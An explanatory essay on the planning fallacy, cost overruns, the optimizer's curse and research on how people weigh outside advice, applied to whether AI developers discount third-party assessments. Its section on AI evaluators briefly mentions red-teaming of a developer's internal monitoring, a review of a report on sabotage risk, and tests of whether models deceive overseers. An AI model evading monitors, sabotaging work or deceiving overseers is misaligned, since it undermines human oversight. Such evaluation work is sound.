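# Why organizations discount outside predictions about their own performance, and whether AI labs do

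## What are the inside view, the outside view and the planning fallacy?

Organizations regularly forecast when their projects will finish, what they will cost and how well their products will perform. These forecasts tend to be too favorable, and organizations often give little weight to outsiders who expect something worse. Psychologists have studied overly favorable planning since the 1970s under the name "planning fallacy". Discounting an outside assessment means giving it less weight than its accuracy warrants, so an organization that considers the assessment and disagrees for good reasons is not discounting it. Both habits matter for the companies that build the most advanced AI systems, because they publish judgments of how capable and how dangerous their own systems are, and only a handful of outside bodies check those judgments.

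The standard example comes from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's own work. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to design a high-school curriculum on judgment and decision making and write its textbook. As he recalls in *Beware the ‘inside view’*, the team met every Friday for about a year and produced a detailed outline, a couple of chapters and a few sample lessons. He then asked everyone to write down, privately, how long it would take to submit a finished draft to the Ministry of Education. Their estimates ranged from one and a half to two and a half years.

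Kahneman asked one member of the team, Seymour Fox, how other teams had done after reaching the same stage. Fox was dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education and an expert in curriculum development. He said that about 40 percent had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also rated their own team slightly below average in skills and resources. The team discussed this for a few minutes and carried on as before. Eight years later it finished the book, which nobody ever used.

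The first failure was that Fox knew the other teams' record but didn't use it in his own estimate, which was in line with everyone else's. The second was that nobody acted on the record once the whole team had heard it. Kahneman cautions that the close match between Fox's range and the actual eight years was a fluke. The story is also one person's recollection of one project, so it illustrates the idea, but evidence for it has to come from elsewhere.

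### Two ways to make a forecast

Kahneman and Tversky set out the theory in *Intuitive Prediction* (1977), a report for the US Defense Department's research agency. Later authors usually cite the 1979 version, which has the same title. A forecaster can have two kinds of information. Singular information concerns the case at hand, such as a new novel's author, style and plot. Distributional information concerns how similar cases turned out, such as how many copies novels of that kind sell. Kahneman and Tversky argued that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and neglect distributional information even when they have it.

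They distinguished an "internal approach" to forecasting from an "external approach". Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid choices and bold forecasts*, called these the inside view and the outside view, and those names stuck. An inside view is a forecast built from the details and plan of the case at hand, while an outside view is built from how similar cases turned out.

The inside view errs toward optimism partly because planners set aside mishaps that are each unlikely, even though the chance that at least one occurs can be large. A building opens on time only if, among other things, no delivery is late, no one strikes and the weather holds. With twenty independent mishaps at 5 percent each, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. Planners who sense this often add some slack, but Kahneman and Tversky thought it was rarely enough, because the adjusted figure stays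 anchored near the original one. The outside view avoids this problem because the record of earlier projects already includes the effects of late deliveries and strikes, so no one has to imagine how the plan will fail.

A forecaster who takes the outside view can still use what insiders know about the case. Kahneman and Tversky proposed starting from the average of a reference class, meaning a set of comparable past cases, and then adjusting toward one's own impression. The better such impressions have predicted outcomes, the larger the adjustment. If *m* is the class average, *x* the estimate that matches one's impression and *r* the correlation between such estimates and results, the corrected forecast is *m* + *r*(*x* − *m*). Suppose novels of a certain type sell 8,000 copies on average and an editor's enthusiasm for a manuscript suggests 40,000. If *r* is 0.25, the forecast should be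 16,000. If the editor's impressions have had no predictive value, *r* is zero and the forecast is 8,000 for every manuscript of that type.

The method needs a reference class, which is not always available. Kahneman and Tversky's examples of nearly unique problems were forecasting the demand for nuclear energy in the year 2000 and the date of a cure for leukemia, where a forecaster has little besides information about the case itself. They suggested that forecasting a different quantity can sometimes help. Development projects in different technologies are hard to compare in dollars but easier to compare by percentage over budget. Someone still has to choose the class, and a forecast about the same manuscript would have a different starting point depending on whether the class was other books by the same author, other books on the same topic or all hardcover novels.

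The planning fallacy is the tendency to expect one's own project to go better than similar past projects did, even when one knows how those projects went. It is narrower than optimism, since a first-time builder who has never heard of a late building may be too optimistic without committing it. Kahneman and Tversky accepted that wishful thinking sometimes contributes, but noted that the error often occurs even when people are penalized for underestimating.

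### What happened with the student theses

In the best early test, described in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross telephoned 37 psychology students at the University of Waterloo who were close to finishing their honors theses. Each student gave a best guess of the submission date, along with the dates they would expect if everything went as well, or as poorly, as it possibly could. The theses took 55.5 days on average, according to the course coordinator's records.

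| Kind of prediction | Average predicted days | Share of students finished by then |
|---|---|---|
| Everything goes as well as possible | 27.4 | 10.8% |
| Best guess | 33.9 | 29.7% |
| Everything goes as poorly as possible | 48.6 | 48.7% |

On average, the students finished about three weeks later than their best guesses, and fewer than half met their own worst-case estimates. The true average delay was longer, because these figures leave out four students who had still not submitted two semesters later. The best guesses still correlated at 0.77 with the actual times, so students who expected to take longer generally did.

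In a second study, Buehler and colleagues tested whether the students had made optimistic predictions to look good. They told some participants that the researchers would compare their predictions with the results, and did not tell the others. Both groups were equally optimistic. Participants expected to finish their schoolwork in 5.8 days, but it took 10.7. They were on average 74 percent sure of meeting their predictions, but only 37 percent did. *Backward planning*, a later article on the same bias, lists similar findings for personal, academic and work-related tasks.

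To learn what people were thinking while they predicted, the researchers had students think aloud into a tape recorder. About 71 percent of the thoughts were plans for doing the work, 3 percent concerned problems that might come up, and 7 percent concerned any past experience. The students could remember earlier delays when asked, but they explained them away. The reasons they gave for their own lateness were more often temporary and specific to one project, such as a broken computer, than the reasons they gave for a friend's. They also showed a weaker tendency to blame outside circumstances, which fell just short of statistical significance. In another study, students who finished a computer assignment late rated their reasons as more temporary and more specific than punctual students did.

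Buehler and colleagues pointed out that these results could have innocent explanations. Students who had to pick a past delay may have picked an exceptional one. People who finish on time may lead steadier lives, so the stable reasons they give may be correct. The results therefore fit the idea that people protect their optimism by treating every past failure as a special case, but don't prove it. Similarly, when an organization reviews a late project and finds a one-off cause, that explanation may be correct or may be a way of protecting its optimism.

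The computer assignment study also tested a remedy. Asking students to recall when they usually finished such work changed little by itself. Other students also had to work out what finish date their usual habits implied for this assignment and describe how they might come to finish then. Their average prediction was almost exactly right, and 60 percent finished by the time they had predicted, compared with 29 percent of students who got no prompting. But the typical error was no smaller. The average improved because predictions that were too long now balanced those that were too short. Predictions based only on the students' remembered record would have been much too pessimistic, because for whatever reason they finished this assignment earlier than they said they usually did. Students therefore had some grounds for expecting to finish earlier than usual, but they overestimated how much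 earlier.

### Method, person and product

The outside view is a forecasting method, whereas an outsider is a person who does not belong to the organization. An outsider may provide a forecast, a test result or a critical review. Fox was an insider who took an outside view when prompted. A consultant who reads a company's plan, finds it sound and endorses its schedule is an outsider taking an inside view.

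Evidence for one of these does not carry over to the others. In their last study, Buehler and colleagues asked 123 other students to predict when particular participants would finish the computer assignment. The participants had predicted 5.5 days and took 6.8. The observers predicted 8.5, so they were too pessimistic by slightly more than the participants had been too optimistic, and they were no more accurate overall. Some observers saw only the participant's own thoughts and plans, with nothing about past performance. They still predicted 8.0 days, which suggests that most of the difference came from being an observer rather than from knowing about past performance.

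This study shows that being outside a project does not guarantee accurate predictions. It does not refute the popular advice in *Planning Fallacy*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, to ask an experienced outsider. The essay holds that such outsiders are often much more accurate than the people doing the work, but the study's observers were students who were not experienced in the essay's sense.

People discussing AI use the term "outside view" even more loosely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, listed things he had heard called an outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to expert surveys and distrusting claims that sound like science fiction. His rough impression was that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. He objected that the other methods gain unearned authority by sharing a name with reference classes, which have a good record. Some readers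 replied that the broad sense is still useful for contrasting reasoning from patterns with reasoning from mechanisms. They may be right, but the narrow sense is safer for judging whether a company should have listened to an outsider, because it separates who made a prediction from how they reached it.

### Who assesses AI systems

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These companies publish assessments of their own models. A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests of what the model can do and how it behaves. A risk report presents the developer's case for how dangerous its models are at a given date. Both may refer to a capability threshold, a level of AI ability at which the developer has said it will take further precautions, such as tighter security.

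In a third-party evaluation, an outside body tests an AI system or reviews a developer's claims about it. One of the most active evaluators is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies how much AI systems can do on their own. METR lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. It produced 12 in partnership with the developer and three without the developer's involvement, all on Chinese models from the DeepSeek and Qwen families. METR accepts no payment for this work, though companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

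METR also reviews documents and whole companies. In March 2026 it published a review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. That month it also described how a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, with the participation of all four companies. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) argues that assessing a company repeatedly is a much more promising way to catch misalignment (AI systems acting on aims their developers did not intend) than the usual assessment of one model at its public release. METR was describing its own project to its supporters, but the reasoning is plausible because a company can use a model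 internally before the public sees it.

Other outside bodies include Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive the people overseeing them, and government institutes such as Britain's AI Security Institute. The European AI Office, which gets technical help from METR, is also a regulator.

Most of what these bodies produce is close study of a single case, without the reference class that an outside view requires. Three weeks spent attacking one company's monitoring system is an example. If a developer should heed the result, it is because the work was competent and the evaluator had less at stake in the answer than the developer did. Research on the planning fallacy supports only part of that argument.

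It is also unclear which way optimism should bias a developer's predictions. *Delusions of Success*, a 2003 article by Lovallo and Kahneman, describes executives as "exaggerating the likely benefits and minimizing the potential pitfalls" of their projects. For a bridge or a factory, both errors make the project look better. For an AI model, the same ability can be both a benefit and a danger. A system that greatly speeds up AI research is a success to its developer's investors and a hazard in its developer's risk report. Optimism could therefore lead a lab to overstate what its systems will achieve and understate how dangerous they are, even when both judgments depend on the same measurement. Buehler's students had no such conflict, because they had no reason to hope their theses would be late.

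## How wrong are organizations about their own projects, and why?

Records of real projects show the same optimism that Buehler found in students' predictions about their theses, though the size of the error varies greatly between projects. The best-known figures come from Bent Flyvbjerg, a planning scholar at Oxford who since the early 2000s has compared the budgets of large projects with their final costs. A cost overrun is the amount by which the final cost exceeds the estimate after adjusting for inflation, and researchers usually give it as a percentage of the estimate.

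### The size of the overruns

Flyvbjerg's original dataset covers 258 transport projects in 20 countries: 167 roads, 58 railways and 33 bridges and tunnels. *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018) reports that 86 percent of them exceeded the budget set when the decision to build was made, and that the average overrun was 28 percent. The railways averaged 44.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 38.4 percentage points, according to Flyvbjerg's *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013). The other 200 projects, most of them roads, therefore averaged about 23 percent. Planners also misjudged demand, and overestimated traffic on nine out of ten rail projects. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors have since enlarged the dataset to 806 and then 2,062 projects, and say the original results hold.

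The sample is not random, because the researchers took every project for which they could get reliable figures. They think the true overruns are larger than the measured ones, because organizations that keep good records probably also manage their projects better, and managers of the worst projects have a reason to withhold the numbers. That is plausible, but averages from other samples differ so much that no single percentage describes infrastructure in general. The average overrun in *Characteristics of Cost Overruns for Dutch Transport Infrastructure Projects* (2013) is 16.5 percent, and individual projects range from 40 percent under budget to 164 percent over. *Cost overruns of infrastructure projects* (Eliasson, 2024) cites averages ranging from 8 percent for Norwegian roads to 135 percent for road projects funded by US development aid.

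Information technology projects have a different pattern. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2022) compared estimated and actual costs for 4,677 projects. The median project was on budget, and underruns were about as common as overruns. But the mean project cost 1.8 times its estimate, because a minority had very large overruns. In the most extreme case, a software customization job budgeted at $1,500 cost $425,000.

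Above about twice the estimate, the costs fit a power law, a distribution in which very large values are rare but far more common than under a bell curve. If *x* is the ratio of actual to estimated cost, the probability density falls in proportion to *x*^−2.3. Among projects that cost more than double their estimate, the share that exceeds any larger ratio *x* is (*x*/2)^−1.3. About 41 percent of them should therefore cost more than four times the estimate and about 12 percent more than ten times, an overrun that a manager who assumes a bell curve would treat as practically impossible. Even more of the real projects exceeded ten times their estimate than this formula predicts. Because the exponent is between 2 and 3, the distribution has a mean but no finite variance, so a standard deviation can't measure the risk.

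These figures may make IT projects look better than they are, too. Only 29 of the 367 firms the researchers contacted agreed to share data, and the sample excludes abandoned projects.

There is less evidence about schedules. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found the same long tail in delays as in costs, but only a subset of their IT projects had the necessary records. They also cite Little's earlier study of 106 software projects at one company. On average, those projects took twice as long as estimated, and the worst ran over by nearly 700 percent.

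A long tail makes it harder to say whether an estimate is biased. The IT budgets were typically estimates of the most likely cost. A planner can get that right and still fall far short of the average cost, because the average includes the occasional disaster. The gap may not matter much for one small project, but an organization that sets its annual budget by adding up a hundred such estimates will probably run out of money.

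### Too sure of the answer

Executives also underestimate how uncertain their forecasts are. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives ranges with 80 percent confidence, about 80 percent of them contain the actual result. *Managerial Miscalibration* (Ben-David, Graham and Harvey, 2013) collected more than 13,300 such ranges for stock market returns from executives over ten years. The actual return fell inside only 36 percent of them. Executives who were too sure about the market were also too sure about their own firms' prospects.

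*The Persistence of Miscalibration* (Boutros, Ben-David and colleagues, 2020) followed individual chief financial officers through 14,800 one-year forecasts of the S&P 500. Their forecasts were right on average, but their ranges were far too narrow. They learned from their misses, but not enough. According to an account in Benefits Canada, an officer whose range had missed the actual return typically adjusted the next one by about 7.5 percentage points, but needed to adjust it by another 23.1 for good calibration. Even the officers with the longest track records never became well calibrated.

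Nobody in these studies was forecasting a project, and the financial officers weren't optimistic about the market on average, so the results don't explain much about why railways go over budget. But they show that experienced professionals can be badly overconfident even when they have no project to get approved. This affects how organizations treat outsiders, because a manager who believes her forecast can be off by at most 5 percent will conclude that an outsider whose figure is 20 percent away has made a mistake.

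### Optimism or deception

Lovallo and Kahneman attribute overruns mainly to sincere optimism. Managers anchor on their first plan and neglect what competitors will do, and pressures inside the organization make their forecasts even more optimistic. If Lovallo and Kahneman are right, insiders should believe the forecasts they publish, make the same errors when they have nothing to gain from them, and forecast better once they take the record of similar projects seriously. Buehler's students, who had no project to get approved, fit this account.

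In a comment on *Delusions of Success*, Flyvbjerg praised the article's treatment of the planning fallacy but argued that it underrated the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts, in which a project's supporters understate its costs or overstate its benefits to win approval. If this strategic misrepresentation is the main cause of forecasting errors, insiders should know more accurate figures than the ones they publish, and the errors should be worst where projects compete for someone else's money.

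The direct evidence comes from interviews. Martin Wachs, a planning scholar who supervised Flyvbjerg's doctoral work, interviewed forecasters in the 1980s. They told him they had repeatedly revised their forecasts because their superiors were not satisfied with the numbers. One planner had reluctantly raised a project's ridership forecast and lowered its cost estimate for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the finished project cost more and carried fewer passengers than forecast, the politician told the press that the staff had made a big mistake. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors heard similar accounts more than a decade later. One planner told them, "You know that the budget is too low," and explained that a high figure would have reduced the chances of national funding.

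These interviews show that some planners mislead on purpose, but not how much this contributes to an average overrun of 28 or 45 percent. The motive also varies between organizations. Eliasson argues that the Swedish Transport Administration, which plans and builds the country's national roads and railways, has no particular reason to understate costs, because its funding does not depend on the estimates for individual projects. Municipalities and businesses that want a new railway do have a reason. Eliasson is affiliated with the Transport Administration, so he is partly judging his own organization, but outsiders can check his argument about its funding.

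Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl gave another reason for suspecting deception when they first published the transport data in 2002. They argued that honestly mistaken planners should have learned from decades of overruns, yet cost estimates had not become more accurate. The financial officers' record weakens this argument. They learned much too slowly even though they found out within a year how each forecast had turned out and had no project to defend. A railway planner may wait a decade to find out, and can attribute a project's delay to unusual geology.

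Flyvbjerg has also softened his position. The 2002 article called strategic misrepresentation, "that is, lying", the best explanation of underestimated costs. By 2009 he and his co-authors described delusion and deception as "complementary rather than alternative explanations", and the 2018 article attributes overruns to both psychological and political bias.

### Disappointment without bias

Overruns can also appear when every forecaster is honest and no forecast is biased. Suppose an organization can choose among ten projects, each truly worth 100. Its analysts estimate each project's value with a random error that averages zero and has a standard deviation of 20. The organization then picks the project with the highest estimate.

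The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected estimate for the winning project is therefore 100 + 1.54 × 20, or about 131. Since the project is worth only 100, the organization should expect it to fall short of its estimate by about 31. This happens even if the analysts do nothing wrong, because the organization chose the project they overestimated the most. With three candidates the winning estimate would average 117, and with a hundred it would average 150.

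The same thing happens with costs. If all ten projects would really cost 100 and the organization builds the one with the lowest estimate, that estimate averages about 69. A project with an estimate of 69 ends up about 45 percent over budget.

Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. It is weaker when the projects' true values differ, because the project that looks best is then more likely to be best. In a correction to their original article, Smith and Winkler (2007) recalculated the size of the disappointment and confirmed that it shrinks as the true values move further apart. If the true values in the example also varied around 100, with a standard deviation of 20, the best-looking project would have an average estimate of about 144 and an average true value of about 122. The organization would still be disappointed, by 22 instead of 31, but its project would be better on average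 than one picked at random.

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, tested whether this effect could be large enough to matter for infrastructure. They took 461 road and rail investments that had competed for a place in Sweden's national plan and treated the listed costs and benefits as the true ones. They then added random errors to simulate forecasts and selected the 100 projects with the highest forecast ratio of benefits to costs. When the errors had a standard deviation of about 30 percent, the selected projects went over budget by about 15 percent on average. When the standard deviation was 50 percent, the average overrun was about 30 percent, close to the average in Flyvbjerg's transport data.

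The simulation depends on error sizes that Eliasson and Fosgerau considered plausible but could not measure, because nobody learns what a rejected project would have cost. The effect also requires that forecasts influence which projects go ahead. Some studies have found little sign that benefit-cost ratios do, though Eliasson and Fosgerau reply that cost alone almost always matters when money is scarce. They acknowledge substantial evidence that deception occurs, but argue that an average overrun cannot prove either deception or optimism, since selection alone could produce it.

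Selection can't explain every error in the record either, because some forecasts were wrong even though no one had used them to choose a project. No one picked the theses of Buehler's students for their early predicted completion dates, and no one selected the market for which the financial officers gave ranges that were too narrow.

### The dispute over baselines and scope

Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, two construction management researchers in Australia, think Flyvbjerg has exaggerated both the overruns and the role of human failings. Their 2018 paper, *Debunking fake news in a post-truth era*, rejects "error or lie" as a false dichotomy. They accept that overruns are common and that deception sometimes plays a part. Forster (2018), in *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns*, quotes them as objecting that Flyvbjerg's reference point for measuring overruns is ambiguous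 and inflates the figures. They would measure from the budget at the signing of the construction contract, which is set later and is usually higher.

They also argue that many overruns come from changes in a project's scope. If a city adds two stations to a planned railway, the railway will cost more than the first estimate, but the city will also get a larger railway. Calling the whole difference a forecasting error would be unfair to the people who priced the original design.

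Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the right baseline depends on the question. A contract budget is suitable for judging whether the builder kept to its price. But they wanted to know whether politicians and managers had accurate figures when they decided to build, and a budget set after that decision could not have informed it. They agreed that scope changes add to costs, but saw the underlying problem as planners repeatedly failing to allow for growth that they know happens.

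Both sides also argued over an Australian study from the Grattan Institute, a think tank, in which only 34 percent of projects went over budget. Flyvbjerg and colleagues pointed out that its researchers had assumed no early overruns for the 68 percent of projects that lacked data on early costs. The researchers had also removed 56 of the 542 projects in their main database as outliers. In a smaller set of 51 projects whose data they gathered by hand, 65 percent went over budget and the average overrun was 52 percent. Love's own earlier sample was even less favorable to his case, with 55 of 58 Australian projects exceeding their contract budgets.

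Flyvbjerg has the stronger argument about baselines, but Swedish data show how much the measured overrun depends on which baseline is used. Eliasson tracked projects from their first appearance in the national investment plan. Their estimated costs rose by almost 60 percent on average before they were ready for construction. A minority of projects accounted for most of this increase, and costs rose by 20 percent or less for half of all projects. In a partly overlapping set of 276 finished projects, the final cost was only 4 percent above the estimate at the government's last go-ahead decision. Swedish planners are accurate on average when measured from that decision. But the government rarely cancels a project once it is in the plan, so the real decision often comes years earlier, when the estimate is much too low.

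The argument about scope doesn't settle why forecasts are too low. Flyvbjerg insists that forecasters should allow for the usual amount of growth, but they may fail to do so because of optimism or deception, or the forecasts may be low because organizations choose projects that look cheap. In 2018, he and his colleagues argued that honest errors would produce about as many overestimates as underestimates. Eliasson and Fosgerau had shown in 2013 that honest errors need not balance in this way when projects are chosen based on their forecasts. In Flyvbjerg's later data on IT projects, overruns and underruns were about equally common, as he and his colleagues expected of honest errors, yet the average project still cost far more than its estimate.

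### Different causes need different remedies

Better information can correct an honest mistake. A planner who expects a railway to cost 100 may revise the figure after learning that similar railways cost 145, which is the idea behind reference class forecasting. But a planner who already expects 145 and writes 100 to win a grant learns nothing from that record, and will change the figure only when understating it is no longer an advantage. Britain's government has moved toward removing that advantage by passing more of the risk of overruns on local transport projects to the local authorities that promote them.

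To correct for selection, a fresh estimate of the chosen project is more useful than an adjustment applied to every project. Adding the same percentage to every estimate can make the total budget accurate, but it leaves the ranking of projects unchanged. Requiring a higher estimated return makes the disappointment larger, because a project then has to be overestimated by more to pass. In the example with ten equal projects, an outsider who examined only the chosen one, with the same typical error of 20, would estimate it at 100 on average, while the insiders' estimate would average 131. The midpoint is about 115, which is still too high, so managers who gave the outsider's estimate the same weight as their own would be giving it too little.

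Eliasson thinks the cause matters less than this suggests. He argues that planners should investigate more projects than the budget can fund and cancel those that turn out too expensive, whether the early estimates were too low because of optimism, dishonesty or chance. This would help in all three cases, but only if somebody is willing to cancel projects. Eliasson describes how hard that becomes once voters regard a project as a promise and housing developers have made plans that depend on it. If the people who decide whether to cancel also understated the cost, a more accurate estimate gives them no new reason to stop.

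## How much weight do people and groups give to outside advice?

A manager who receives an outsider's estimate has to decide how far to move toward it. Since the 1990s, psychologists have measured how far people move toward advice, mostly in a laboratory task where an "adviser" offers an opinion and a "judge" makes the decision.

### The judge-adviser experiment

The judge first answers a question with a number, such as the yearly tuition at a particular university. The experimenter then shows the judge an adviser's answer to the same question. The judge gives a final answer, which may be the same as the first. From these three numbers the experimenter calculates the weight of advice:

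weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

A judge who first estimates $30,000, sees an adviser's estimate of $40,000 and settles on $33,000 has moved $3,000 of the $10,000 between the two estimates, so the weight on the advice is 0.3. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. Researchers usually also record a 0 when a judge moves away from the advice, which makes people look slightly more receptive than they are.

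*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) reports experiments in which judges gave more weight to their own opinions than to an adviser's, a tendency the paper calls egocentric discounting. Judges also quickly formed a view of how reliable an adviser was, and advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one. *Seeking advice*, a later article on how people sample opinions, describes the underweighting of other people's estimates as the most consistent finding in this research.

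Across 53 articles, with 129 separate samples and 17,296 participants, the average weight of advice was 0.39. The true figure is probably a little lower, because studies that found low weights seem to be missing from the published record. Judges who believed their adviser was good, for instance because the experimenter described the adviser as an expert, gave the advice a weight of 0.48. The weight was 0.38 when judges had no indication of the adviser's quality, and still 0.32 when they believed the adviser was poor. The adviser's actual accuracy had no effect separate from what judges believed about the adviser.

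The weight also depended on the kind of question. Judges who knew nothing about the adviser's quality gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer, such as the distance between two cities, and 0.55 on matters of opinion and uncertain forecasts, such as stock prices. Most evidence for egocentric discounting comes from factual questions, and people may be more open to advice about the future.

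### How much weight is right

Researchers usually compare these figures with 0.5, the weight a judge gives advice by averaging the adviser's answer with their own. Averaging helps because two people often err in opposite directions, so their errors partly cancel. But 0.5 is the right weight only when judge and adviser are equally accurate.

The general rule follows from a short calculation. Call the judge's error *e*₁, the adviser's error *e*₂ and the weight of advice *w*. The error of the final answer is (1 − *w*)*e*₁ + *we*₂. Let *A* be the judge's mean squared error, meaning the average of *e*₁² over many questions, and let *B* be the adviser's. If the two errors are independent and the adviser is right on average, the cross term averages zero, and the mean squared error of the final answer is

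(1 − *w*)²*A* + *w*²*B*

This is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − *w*)*A* + 2*wB*, equals zero, which gives

*w* = *A* / (*A* + *B*)

The right weight to give an adviser's estimate is the judge's mean squared error divided by the sum of the judge's and the adviser's mean squared errors, so judges with worse records should give advice more weight.

Suppose a team estimates how many months its projects will take. Its estimates are right on average, and their errors have a standard deviation of 2 months. An outside adviser is also right on average, but with a standard deviation of 3 months. Without bias, the mean squared error is the standard deviation squared, so *A* is 4 for the team and *B* is 9 for the adviser. The right weight on the adviser's estimate is therefore 4/13, or 0.31, even though the adviser is less accurate than the team.

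Now suppose the team is also too optimistic by 3 months on average and does not correct for it. Its mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias, 4 + 9 = 13. The right weight on the adviser's estimate becomes 13/22, or 0.59, although the adviser is no more accurate than before.

| Situation | Typical error of the team alone | Right weight of advice | Typical error after taking the advice |
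|---|---|---|---|
| Neither is biased | 2.0 months | 0.31 | 1.7 months |
| Only the team is biased, by 3 months | 3.6 months | 0.59 | 2.3 months |
| Both share the bias of 3 months | 3.6 months | 0.31 | 3.4 months |

(The typical error is the square root of the mean squared error.)

A team with the planning fallacy believes it is in the first row of the table when it is in the second. It may know that it has better information than the adviser, do the arithmetic correctly, and still give the advice a weight of 0.31, about half of what it should. It would discount the adviser because it does not count its own optimism as a source of error, even if it felt no vanity or ill will.

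In the third row, a consultant reads the team's plan and takes the same inside view. The consultant's errors are no longer independent of the team's, so the simple formula does not apply. Averaging the two forecasts can reduce random error, but no choice of weights removes a bias they share.

The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much accuracy people lose through egocentric discounting. If a judge and an adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, a judge who always gives the advice a weight of 0.39 has a mean squared error only about 5 percent above the lowest possible. But many judges don't compromise at all. They either keep their own number or switch to the adviser's, which an average of 0.39 can hide. A judge who keeps the first answer 61 times in 100 and adopts the advice the other 39 times also averages 0.39, but has double the lowest possible mean squared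 error, unless the judge can tell which answer is better.

The loss from underweighting advice also grows with the number of advisers. According to Yaniv et al. (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether there are two, four or eight of them. If everyone is equally accurate and independent, two advisers should get a combined weight of 0.67 and eight should get 0.89. Even so, *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments* (2007) reports that participants gained substantially from the advice.

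### What power does

Executives who hear from outside assessors usually have more power than students in laboratory experiments. *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See, Morrison and colleagues, 2011) tested whether power affects how people use advice. In one experiment, 254 adults estimated the value of the coins in three jars. Some then wrote about a time when they had power over others, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. Everyone then saw an adviser's answers, which were in fact the correct values rounded to the nearest dollar.

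Participants who had recalled having power gave the advice a weight of 0.19, compared with 0.28 for those who had recalled lacking power and 0.26 for the control group. Feeling powerful therefore made people less receptive to advice, while feeling powerless had little effect. Those who had recalled having power were also more confident in their initial estimates, which were no more accurate than anyone else's.

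Another experiment asked 126 students to estimate university tuitions and gave them advice of uneven quality, taken from students who had done the task earlier. High-power students gave the advice an average weight of 0.19, and low-power students gave it 0.25. After revising their answers, the high-power students were off by $10,015 on average and the low-power students by $8,748. That difference in accuracy is not statistically significant by the usual standard (*p* = 0.086), so the evidence that power harms accuracy is weaker than the evidence that it reduces advice taking.

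See and colleagues also surveyed 208 professionals who were about to start business school. The professionals rated their own power at work, and about four coworkers of each professional rated how much that person took other people's input. Professionals who reported more power were rated as taking less input, but the link was weak (a simple correlation of −0.09). It was statistically significant only after the researchers adjusted for gender, how long the coworkers had known the person, and how good a leader they thought the person was.

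Feeling powerful may lead people to discount expert advice as much as novice advice. In four experiments reported in *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012), participants who felt little or no power gave experts more weight than novices, while participants who felt powerful discounted both equally. The researchers attributed this partly to competitiveness, since powerful people may treat an expert's advice as a contest over who is right. When the researchers made powerful participants feel cooperative toward the adviser, those participants gave experts more weight than novices. Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025 after finding research misconduct in other papers, though Gino denies committing misconduct. The result about experts should count for less until other researchers have repeated it.

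### What deciding together does

Organizations seldom leave an important forecast to one person, and working together may make people less open to outside advice. In *The Cost of Collaboration*, Minson and Mueller (2012) found that people who made numerical estimates in pairs gave less weight to the judgments of outside peers than people who worked alone. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of the study, *Collaboration Can Breed Overconfidence*, reports 252 participants and attributes the difference to greater confidence among those who had worked with someone else.

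Pairs have some reason to give outside advice less weight than individuals do, because their joint estimate already combines two opinions. If the partners and the adviser are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the pair's estimate has half the mean squared error of one person's, and the right weight for the adviser's estimate falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

The pairs' accuracy is evidence against this defense. Pairs started with an advantage over people working alone but lost it because they gave outside input less weight. Their revised estimates would have been significantly more accurate if they had weighted that input as much as individuals did. Minson and Mueller (2013) stood by their conclusion in a published exchange with critics.

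Two strangers in a laboratory bring separate opinions, but colleagues who have read the same plan and worked toward the same deadline share many of their errors. A committee of ten may therefore have far fewer than ten independent opinions, yet its members can feel as confident as if ten people had checked the answer separately. The experiments did not test such groups, but shared errors and excess confidence would both make a committee's discounting of outside advice worse.

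### Teams that stop talking to outsiders

Engineers have long called a similar problem in companies the not-invented-here syndrome, the tendency of an established group to believe that it has a monopoly on knowledge in its field and that outsiders have nothing important to offer. Katz and Allen (1980), in *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome*, looked for it in 50 project groups at the research facility of a large American corporation. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, staff listed everyone they had talked to about work. Managers rated each project's technical performance on a seven-point scale.

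Groups whose members had spent an average of 1.5 to 5 years on the project scored between 4.8 and 4.9 for performance. Groups with a shorter average scored 4.3 and those with a longer one 4.1, and none of the ten groups with the longest averages was among the facility's better performers. Among groups averaging at least 2.5 years, those with more time on the project had less contact with professionals outside the company. *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), the published version, attributes the decline mainly to reduced communication.

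That explanation is plausible, but the study supports the syndrome only indirectly. Katz and Allen counted conversations and did not record whether a group heard a useful outside idea and turned it down. Members of older groups also talked less to one another, though Katz and Allen had expected a closed group to become more tightly knit. The older groups' contact with suppliers and customers did not fall. These groups may have become specialized or complacent without thinking any less of outsiders. Weaker engineers may also have stayed longest on the same projects.

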